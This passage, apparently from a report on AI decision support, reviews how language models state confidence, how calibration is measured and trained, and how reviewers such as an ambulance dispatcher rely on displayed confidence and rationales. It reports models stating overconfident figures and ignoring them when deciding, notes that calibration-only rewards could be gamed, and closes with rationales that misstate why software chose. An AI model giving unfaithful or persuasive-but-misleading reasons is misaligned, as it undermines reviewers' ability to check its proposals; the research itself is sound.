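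The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct proposal has a higher confidence level than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5. System A scores 0.5 and system B scores 0.74.

A real system can be well calibrated and still be bad at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training models to state their confidence on mathematics problems. One of them made a model with 30 billion parameters behave like system A, with an ECE of 0.023, practically the best in the comparison, but an AUROC of 0.508. Its Brier score of 0.143 is almost exactly what a model with the same accuracy (82.8%) would get by stating 82.8%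 every time.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each and then attempted them. The analysis excluded thirteen that were already solved or badly stated. The model's stated probabilities for the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

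Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had marked 75% or higher and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use this ranking to decide which problems deserve computing time, but should ignore the percentages. The AUROC is also uncertain, because there were only nine successes and some of them came from applying the same method to linked problems.

### Six ways to obtain a confidence level

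Developers can get a confidence level from a language model in several ways, and can combine some of them.

| Method | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Little computing, but the provider must make them available | A probable wording is a probably right answer |
| Asking for a number | A few more words of output | The stated number reflects the chance of being right |
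| Agreement among repeated samples | Several runs per question | Mistakes differ from run to run |
| Probes of internal states | Access to the model's internals, and cases with known answers | The same internal patterns accompany mistakes in new cases |
| Training with a scoring rule | A training run and thousands of questions with checkable answers | What the model learns on them carries over to other questions |
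| Recalibration | Past cases with known answers | New cases resemble the past ones |

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software can read the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the options and rescale them to add up to 100%. If the model gives "University" 0.56 and "General" 0.14, and spreads the rest over other tokens, the confidence level for the University Hospital is 0.56 / 0.70 = 80%.

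The probability a model assigns to its answer token no longer works as a confidence level when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once the reasoning contains a sentence such as "therefore the answer should be C", the token C becomes very probable whether or not the reasoning is sound. The probability then mostly measures how likely the model is to repeat its own conclusion.

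The developer can instruct the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model, including those whose providers hide the token probabilities. When Michael and colleagues compared stated numbers with token probabilities on three models, the stated numbers were calibrated about as well or slightly better, but they were much coarser. Across the chat models in the study, 91% of stated confidence levels in one test were multiples of five.

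The meaning of the stated number is less clear. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that it follows the model's readiness to commit to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared stated confidence in four models with recalibrated token probabilities and found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4. The stated numbers were worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But each measure helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the analysis accounted for the other, so the two are not interchangeable measures of the same quantity.

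A system can produce a confidence level by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. If the model names the University Hospital in eight of ten answers, its confidence level is 80%. The system also needs a way to judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. This method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model's information wrongly places the clot-removal team at the General, all ten answers may name the General and the screen will show 100%.

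**Probes of internal states.** A probe is a small statistical model that uses the numbers inside an AI model's network, recorded while it produces an answer, to predict whether the answer is right. Researchers train the probe on questions with known answers. Running it takes little computation, but developers who rent a model from a commercial provider usually can't see the model's internal states.

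**Training with a scoring rule.** In this method the model answers many questions, states its confidence each time, and gets a reward that depends on both. A common reward, from a method by Damani and colleagues called RLCR, subtracts the Brier penalty from the result:

reward = *y* − (*p* − *y*)².

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, while a wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. The separate correctness term, *y*, matters because a model rewarded only for calibration could score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence, as Finlay and colleagues note.

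Such training has a weakness that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and used the same few high values for right and wrong answers. A model that learns by trial and error gets feedback only on the values it tries. In the mathematics of this kind of training, the push towards or away from a value is proportional to how often the model already uses it:

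push on value *i* = π*ᵢ*(*uᵢ* − *J*),

where π*ᵢ* is the probability of stating that value, *uᵢ* its expected reward and *J* the average reward. A value that the model states once in a thousand attempts therefore hardly changes, even if it would be the right one.

In the plotted training run, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, which could mean that the model had only moved the confidence levels it gives most often closer to its average accuracy. In tests across eight mathematics benchmarks, however, the same kind of training improved both measures, raising AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 and lowering ECE from 0.34 to 0.14.

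Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence levels. The target confidence for each example is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the result of the attempt itself, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solved a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, the target is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 for a right solution and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for a wrong one. After this training, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.86. Results were worse when the model could state only "low", "medium" or "high", with an ECE of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.80.

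**Recalibration.** Developers can also correct a model's confidence levels without changing the model. If proposals marked 90% have been right 75% of the time, the screen shows 75% instead. This takes little effort and works however the confidence levels were produced. But a correction that keeps the proposals in the same order can't improve discrimination, which is how well the confidence levels separate right proposals from wrong ones.

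Correcting a model's confidence levels also requires many cases. In the study of conjectures, the model settled three of the eight problems to which it had assigned 80% to 89% confidence. A simple correction would display the observed rate, 38%, for such problems, but with only eight cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 69%.

### How well language models do

In the broadest recent measurement, a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions, including science trivia, logic puzzles from a law school admission test and reading comprehension. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. Confidence had a strong positive correlation with accuracy, so it was informative, but it varied too little with difficulty. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where average accuracy was 58.6%,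 and all but the smallest were underconfident on the easy science and reading questions.

The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers can score answers immediately. On average, the models overestimated the probability of being within one year (34.2% stated, 9.6% actual) and underestimated the probability of being within 20 years (80.5% stated, 92.0% actual).

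LifeEval also allows an unusually clean comparison between models because most were about equally accurate. The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time.

| Model | Type | Guess right | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 |
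| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 |

Stated and actual probability correlated much more closely for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than for the chat models (0.94 versus 0.48). LifeEval may favor the reasoning models, since a model that has memorized the life tables can calculate the answer.

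Psychologists have long observed the same *hard-easy effect* in people. A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. When questions get harder, accuracy falls by more than confidence does, and the difference appears as overconfidence. The overall figure of nine points therefore depends on how hard the researchers' questions were. It may also be too low, because they kept only the questions that every model answered in the required format. That left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles, and the discarded ones may have been harder.

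*ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), tests 15 models, up to early 2026, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses among four answers and states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better, and five of the models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105).

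ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model (Gemini 3.1 Pro, right 82.7% of the time) is not the best calibrated. That rests on a difference between the two leaders that disappears in rounding, and on reading the Brier score as a measure of calibration alone. A more useful finding is that Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all four categories of question. Overconfidence is common, but it is not inevitable.

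Overconfidence has not disappeared from newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how models answer questions from evidence, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in nearly all of its answers. For those answers, its stated confidence averaged 98%, but only about 82% were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated, except for mild overconfidence when the relevant evidence was buried. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of about 16 points is far smaller than the 51 points its Ultra version showed on open conjectures, as the hard-easy effect would predict. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and the model chose the conjectures itself.

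### Before, during and after the work

A model can state its confidence at several points. Before it starts, it can estimate only how likely it is to solve a problem of this kind, which is useful for deciding whether to wait for its answer. After it finishes, it can also take its solution into account, and this later estimate is useful for deciding whether to follow the answer.

Finlay and colleagues trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, and rewarded them for matching a different target each time. If six of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the target before reasoning is 75% for all eight. The target after reasoning is 100% for each right answer and 0% for each wrong one. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the confidence stated after reasoning was 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that asks for confidence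 only once. They chose the best version of each model using the same 1,000 problems on which they reported these figures, which probably makes all of the methods look better than they are.

The final confidence level depended mostly on how hard the question looked and only slightly on the model's solution. On question sets unlike the training problems, it was on average 5.0 points higher than the initial level when the answer was right and 3.6 points lower when it was wrong.

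A model's confidence estimates can get worse as it works on a long task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models 499 software repair tasks and asked for a new estimate after every action. All of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence rose even on tasks they eventually failed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others, although they had done well on LifeEval. Calculating a probability from a remembered table may be easier than predicting whether a repair will work.

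A reviewer who can read the model's reasoning may also look for doubt in its wording. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording matches the model's internal confidence. They had another language model rate how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared the rating with three estimates of internal confidence. The first used token probabilities. The second combined these with the model's internal states and carried doubts about earlier steps forward to later ones. The third sampled ten alternative continuations at each step and counted how many agreed with the original, which can mean 200 extra samples for a long text.

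The models' wording was a poor guide to their accuracy and confidence. A small DeepSeek model got 6% of a set of very hard expert questions right and 40% of a set of multiple-choice science questions, but its wording was nearly as decisive on the first set (0.68) as on the second (0.74). Training a Llama model on long reasoning texts lowered the decisiveness of its wording on the science questions from 0.80 to 0.46, but its confidence as measured by token probabilities rose slightly. Prompts that improve the match between wording and confidence in ordinary chat models had almost no effect on the reasoning models.

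How faithfully the wording reflects the model's confidence depends heavily on how that confidence is estimated. Over whole reasoning texts, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but at only 0.10 with the estimate from repeated samples, so the model may not have a single internal confidence that its wording could express.

### Whether models act on the confidence they state

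If a stated confidence level means anything to the model, it should affect what the model does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one cost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. With confidence *c*, answering is worthwhile when

*c* − (1 − *c*)λ ≥ 0, or *c* ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

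With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer if it is at least 50% confident. The threshold rises to 91% with a penalty of 10 points and to 99% with a penalty of 100.

The models answered almost every question at every penalty, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues then applied the formula to the models' stated confidence levels. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the results of all ten models, in one case from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But the stated confidence was too high, so every result was still negative, and a model that never answered would have scored higher than all ten.

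Barkan and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each earning a dollar if the model succeeded and costing a dollar if it failed. The models' choices were approximately rational given their stated chances of success, but they did badly because they overestimated those chances. Some models learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half of the offers, which was the right proportion, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before.

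The two findings can both be true because the experiments tested different things. The contract experiment kept the stakes fixed and tested whether a model accepts more often when it states a higher chance. The other experiment tested whether the model demands more confidence when mistakes have worse consequences. Models may also treat questions like an exam, where most of their training rewards giving some answer, and contracts as a business decision. Either way, a developer who wants a system to abstain below a certain confidence should put the threshold in ordinary code and not rely on the model to apply it.

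### Beyond the test questions

Calibration carries over unevenly to new kinds of questions. The 30-billion-parameter model that Finlay and colleagues trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.022 on mathematics and 0.025 on graduate-level science questions. Its ECE was 0.111 on trivia and 0.399 on a set of obscure factual questions, only 5% of which it answered correctly. In the experiments by Wang, Luo and colleagues, RLCR with their preparatory training had about twice the ECE on general questions as on mathematics (0.18 against 0.09). Calibration seems to suffer most when the new questions are much harder than the old ones. This is a problem for human review, because reviewers most need accurate confidence levels in difficult cases.

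Good discrimination can help a system stay calibrated when the mix of cases changes. Suppose systems A and B move to a city where only 20 of 100 cases are of the kind that B marks 90%, and the other 80 are of the kind it marks 50%. If each kind is as hard as before, about 18 + 40 = 58 proposals will be right. B is still calibrated because its confidence levels still match how often it is right on each kind of case. A still shows 70% for every case, so it is now overconfident by 12 points.

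B has no such protection against changes in the cases behind a given confidence level. If the University Hospital's clot-removal team stops working at night, proposals marked 90% may be right only 60% of the time during those hours, and staff won't be able to detect the drop from the old data. The service therefore has to keep comparing confidence levels with recent results.

Testing a confidence level requires results, and there are none for the hospital that the dispatcher did not choose. The service can still check parts of the proposal. A scan at the hospital shows whether a large artery was blocked, so the service can test the stated probability of a blockage as easily as a weather forecast. However, the probabilities for the diagnosis can be well calibrated even if the confidence levels for the choice of hospital are not.

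Even when the percentage refers only to the success of the proposed action, the reviewer's decisions distort the record of outcomes. Suppose 100 proposals marked 80% include 80 that would succeed. The dispatcher rejects 20 she doubts, 12 of which would have failed. Of the 80 she follows, 72 (90%) succeed. A developer who looks only at these cases will conclude that the system is underconfident and raise the displayed figure to 90%, although the proposals are no better.

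A fairer test would draw a random sample from all proposals, including those she rejected, and ask stroke specialists to judge them afterwards, seeing the scans but not the confidence levels. The service would then know how often specialists with hindsight agree with proposals marked 80%. The specialists may make the same mistakes as the software, especially if it learned from their past decisions, but there may be no better standard for a choice like this.

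## What reviewers do with a displayed confidence level

A confidence level can be accurate and still do no good if the reviewer gives it too much weight or too little. Psychologists studied how people respond to confident advice long before any of it came from an AI, often in *judge-advisor experiments*. The participant (the judge) makes an estimate, receives an advisor's estimate, and may then revise her own. Researchers measure the advisor's influence by how far she moves:

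weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

Suppose a person first guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, hears 170 from an advisor and settles on 165. She has moved 15 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight she gave it is 15/20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

### Confident human advisors

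Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. His confidence made him seem more knowledgeable, and in the third experiment it also made students think he had made more correct judgments. Price and Stone use the term *confidence heuristic* for the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often.

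That assumption is often sensible, because confident people are often better informed. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied confidence and accuracy separately to see what happens when confidence carries no information. In the larger of their two experiments, 377 participants estimated people's weights from five photographs, with help from a fictional advisor. Each advisor was either highly confident or not, and either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five.

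When participants never learned the right answers, they gave confident advisors a weight of 0.93 and unconfident ones 0.60, and the advisor's accuracy made no difference. When they learned after each photograph whether the advisor had been right, they gave accurate advisors a weight of 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53, and confidence no longer had a significant effect.

A third group could buy this feedback with one of the lottery tickets they were earning. Of those with an unconfident advisor, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. An advisor's confidence therefore discouraged people from buying the feedback that would have exposed overconfidence.

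The dispatcher is usually in the same position as the participants who got no feedback, because she never learns how a patient would have fared at the other hospital. Not everyone follows the heuristic, though. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation leaves little uncertainty.

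### When the advisor is a classifier

An AI's confidence level can be more trustworthy than a financial advisor's, because developers can test and correct it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people make good use of reliable confidence levels. Their 72 online participants guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts such as age, education and occupation. The AI was a conventional classifier trained on census data, and its probabilities closely matched how often it was right.

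Participants first made their own guess, then chose between that guess and the AI's prediction. Half of them also saw a message such as "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". Each participant got eight cases from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so uncertain predictions were much more common than in a random sample.

When participants were not shown the AI's confidence level, they switched to its prediction about equally often at every level. When they were shown it, they switched more often if the AI's confidence was above 80% and, if anything, less often if it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its prediction. Showing confidence levels thus led participants to rely on the AI more in the right cases, but it did not make their final decisions more accurate.

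Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the same cases being hard for both people and the AI. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every confidence level. People already mostly agreed with the AI when its confidence was high, and their own judgment was no better than the AI's when its confidence was low.

A shift in reliance may achieve little under these conditions, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose the AI is confident in 50 of 100 cases. A participant disagrees with it in eight of them, and the AI is right in seven of the eight. Seeing the confidence level leads him to switch to the AI's answer in six of these disagreements instead of four. If the extra switches are typical of the eight, he gains 1.5 right decisions. In the other 50 cases he disagrees 20 times, and the AI is right in 11 of those. He now switches five times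 instead of ten and, on the same assumption, loses half a right decision. The net gain is one right decision in 100, which is probably too small to detect in an experiment with 72 people.

The researchers also tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI by withholding marital status, the most informative fact, from one version of it and telling participants so. This made no significant difference. But in a separate test, that version was right 83% of the time, compared with 84% for the full version, so marital status added very little. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a reviewer has important information that the AI lacks.

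### The condition for a gain

Suppose a reviewer follows every proposal above a certain confidence level and decides the remaining cases herself. On the cases where she follows the AI, she does exactly as well as it does. Any difference must come from the remaining cases. If they make up a share *s* of the total, and on them she is right with frequency *h* and the AI with frequency *a*, then

accuracy together − accuracy of the AI alone = *s*(*h* − *a*).

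She improves on the AI only if *h* is greater than *a*, so she must do better than the AI on the cases it marks as uncertain. How good she is on the other cases makes no difference.

For example, system B from the previous section marked 50 proposals at 90% confidence and another 50 at 50%. Two dispatchers, Ruth and Tom, each get 65 of these 100 cases right when they work alone. Ruth is better at the cases that are hard for the AI.

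| Right decisions | AI alone | Ruth alone | Tom alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases marked 90% | 45 | 35 | 43 |
| 50 cases marked 50% | 25 | 30 | 22 |
| All 100 cases | 70 | 65 | 65 |

If each follows the AI on the cases marked 90% and decides the others alone, Ruth gets 45 + 30 = 75 right and Tom gets 45 + 22 = 67. Both do better than they would without the AI, but Tom does worse than the AI alone. The service cannot tell from average accuracy which of them should overrule the software. It would have to compare each of them with the AI on just the uncertain cases.

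Tom could still improve on the AI if he knew which uncertain cases he was good at. Suppose that in ten of them he has definite local knowledge, such as knowing that a bridge is closed, and gets nine right where the AI gets five. If he decides only those ten and follows the AI on the other 90, he gets 45 + 9 + 20 = 74 right. He can do this without being better than the AI on the uncertain cases overall, but he needs a good sense of when to rely on himself, which he can't get from the AI's confidence level alone.

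### Later experiments with classifiers

A later study of a similar task, *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), did find a gain. Each of its 445 participants classified people from one of three data sets: the census data, records of German borrowers, or records of students who might pass or fail a course. The AI was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and was right in 76% to 88% of the selected cases. Participants who saw its uncertainty made more accurate decisions than those who saw only its prediction, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

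Marusich and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by making 100 copies of each case with small random changes and recording how much the classifier's probability varied. They used the known answers to check that the estimates were good before showing them to anyone. They caution that the procedure is not meant for real use, where nobody knows the answers in advance. The result shows that people can benefit from good uncertainty information, but not whether working software could supply it.

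Zhang and colleagues may have found no such gain because their groups were smaller and they deliberately included many cases in which the AI was unsure and people had little to add. On the census data, the AI in the later experiment was right 88% of the time, compared with 75% in the earlier one. When most predictions are correct, a display that persuades people to follow the confident ones can raise their accuracy even if people are no help with the rest. That would be a gain over people who see only predictions, which is easier to achieve than a gain over the AI alone.

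A displayed confidence level can also make decisions worse. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) asked 135 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, first alone and then with advice from one of three image classifiers. All three classifiers used VGG-19, an older neural network design, but had different amounts of training, so that one was worse than people, one about equal and one better. Some participants saw only the classifier's first choice, highlighted in green. Others saw several categories in shades of green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

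| Classifier | Effect on the odds of switching | Effect on the odds of a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | +56% | −23% |
| About equal | +41% | No significant effect |
| Better than people | −30% | +14% |

These are changes in odds, so the effects on accuracy are smaller than they look. For a participant who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, the confidence display would lower accuracy to about 75% with the worst classifier and raise it to 82% with the best.

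Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the worst classifier misled people because its confidence levels were also the least well calibrated, but they could not separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. Participants who saw confidence levels also saw the classifier's second and third choices, while the others saw only one category, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the additional suggestions.

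*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports experiments that compared calibrated with miscalibrated confidence levels. Overconfidence reduced people's accuracy gain from the AI by an estimated 4.7 percentage points, and the statistical analysis traced this harm to misuse (overreliance). Underconfidence reduced the gain through disuse (underreliance). Miscalibration can therefore do harm by itself, which supports the suggestion about the worst image classifier. A dispatcher who gets little feedback would have no good way to notice that the confidence levels are wrong.

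### What users infer from a language model's answer

Language models usually answer without giving a percentage, so users have to guess how reliable an answer is from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these guesses with the models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities. The 301 participants each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated the two fairly well.

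| Model | Questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, which may be partly due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues sampled them roughly evenly across levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and participants had no reason to expect such hard questions. But this does not explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones within the same set.

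In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, the short ones 24 to 34, and the shortest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Users had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at judging which answers were right (the AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest responses). A developer who adds three sentences of reasons to a proposal may therefore raise the reviewer's confidence in it without helping her judge whether it is right.

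The wording also had a strong effect on users' confidence, which was lowest for answers that began with "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's internal confidence, so they could later select the responses in which the two matched. For these responses, users' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This selection simulates a model whose wording matches its internal confidence, but no participant used such a model.

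Yet users' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge that the questions required, and across these experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. Recognizing a doubtful answer did not help them, because they had no better answer to replace it with. A reviewer who can order a test or call a colleague would benefit more, because she would know when to do so.

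The three models in these experiments are now old, but a more recent experiment suggests that the problem persists. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI selects it and places it on a board the person can't see. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rarely asked for clarification, even when the description was vague. In a separate test, 210 people read recorded exchanges and judged whether the AI had placed the intended piece. When shown the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and did no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50).

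The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message, and an expression of doubt to messages about wrong placements. Acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36%, while participants still accepted 74% of the right ones. But the researchers knew which placements were wrong, so they could target the doubts much better than a model could. When they placed the same expressions according to the model's own uncertainty, which separated right from wrong placements only slightly better than chance (about 0.55), participants responded to the doubts but did not make better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

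### Percentages, words and frequencies

None of these experiments compares percentages, words and frequencies on the same task with the same AI, so it is hard to say which works best. The second experiment by Marusich and colleagues comes closest. Participants saw the same kind of uncertainty information in several visual forms and performed similarly with all of them. This suggests that the quality of the estimate matters more than how it is displayed, at least when the displays contain roughly the same information.

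Zhang and colleagues chose frequencies because earlier research indicated that people understand them better than probabilities. Their wording, "Correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one," also makes clear what the number refers to, which a bare "80%" does not. A percentage with an equally specific label would be just as clear on this point.

Words are easy to read, and users in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues put the three phrases in the right order. But if the developer uses "likely" for 85% and the dispatcher takes it to mean 60%, she will reject proposals that she should accept. A phrase can also cover too wide a range. In the earlier example of two options, B was better than A only if its chance of success was above 45%. "Somewhat likely" could cover both 40% and 50%, so she could not tell which option to choose. In a case like this, a number is worth the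 extra effort to read, provided the software can distinguish 40% from 50%.

### The reviewer's own confidence

Tom could improve on the AI only because he knew when to rely on himself. People do consider their own confidence when deciding whether to follow an AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants reported their confidence before seeing the AI's prediction. Each additional point of confidence lowered the odds that they would adopt a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. A person who would otherwise adopt it half of the time would, with one more point of confidence, adopt it about 37% of the time.

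Following your own confidence helps only if it is a good guide to whether you are right. In the same experiment, participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's prediction, although the researchers had told them the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. They would probably have done much better by following every prediction.

Working with an AI can also change how confident people are in themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, gave 270 online participants the census income task in three stages of 40 cases each. Participants worked alone in the first and third stages and saw a random forest's predictions and confidence levels in the second. The AI was right 80% of the time in that stage and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was well calibrated. For each case, participants gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the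 AI's prediction.

Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's in the second stage and stayed closer in the third, though less so. Their accuracy, about 64% without the AI's help, did not change significantly. The AI's confidence matched its own accuracy but was much too high for most of the people who moved towards it. During the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its level made their calibration worse. Moving closer improved the calibration of the 25 overconfident participants who were more confident than the AI.

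No group went through all three stages without the AI, so some of the change could be due to practice, though practice alone would not easily explain why confidence moved partly back after the AI was gone. The main result also covers only each person's average confidence, so it does not show whether participants became worse at telling apart the cases they knew well and those they did not, which Tom needs to do. If he came to feel 80% sure about every case, he could no longer pick out the ten in which he should overrule the software.

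Among participants who made the final decisions themselves with the AI's advice, those whose confidence was worse calibrated tended to reject more correct AI predictions and have lower final accuracy, although they also accepted fewer wrong predictions. These correlations don't prove that worse calibration caused the mistakes.

Asking reviewers to commit to an answer first does not fully prevent this influence. Participants in this experiment answered first in every case, and their confidence still shifted, presumably because of the confidence levels they had seen in earlier cases. Feedback helped more: when participants learned after each case whether they had been right, their confidence moved less towards the AI's, and in the third stage it was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. An ambulance service could give dispatchers feedback on the parts of a decision that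 have a known outcome, such as whether the patient had a blocked large artery.

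## What a stated rationale can show: faithful, checkable and persuasive reasons

The dispatcher's screen also gives two sentences of reasons for choosing the University Hospital. Such a rationale is *faithful* if it names the considerations that actually produced the proposal. It is *checkable* if it lets the reviewer test the proposal with less effort than deciding unaided. It is *persuasive* if it makes her more likely to accept the proposal, whether or not the proposal is right.

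Researchers have mostly contrasted faithful explanations with convincing ones. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who separated explanations that satisfy people from those that accurately reflect a model's internal reasoning. A further question is whether an explanation helps anyone check the answer.

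A rationale from the dispatcher's software could have some of these properties and lack others. In one possible case, the patient really has a blocked large artery, so the University Hospital is the right choice.

- **A valid argument that played no part in the choice.** The crew has typed "we'd go to the University" in the notes, and the software follows such notes whatever the symptoms. The rationale still gives the argument about the artery and the clot-removal team. The argument is sound, but the software would have proposed the same hospital for a broken wrist.
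- **A true report of a bad ground.** The rationale reads "Most patients from this district went to the University Hospital last year", and that is indeed what the software relied on. Where other patients went has no bearing on what this one needs. The dispatcher can see this and decide for herself.
- **A fluent argument for a wrong answer.** The software proposes the General and explains: "In a stroke, brain tissue dies every minute. The General is eleven minutes closer." Both sentences are true and relevant, but they leave out that the General can't remove the clot.

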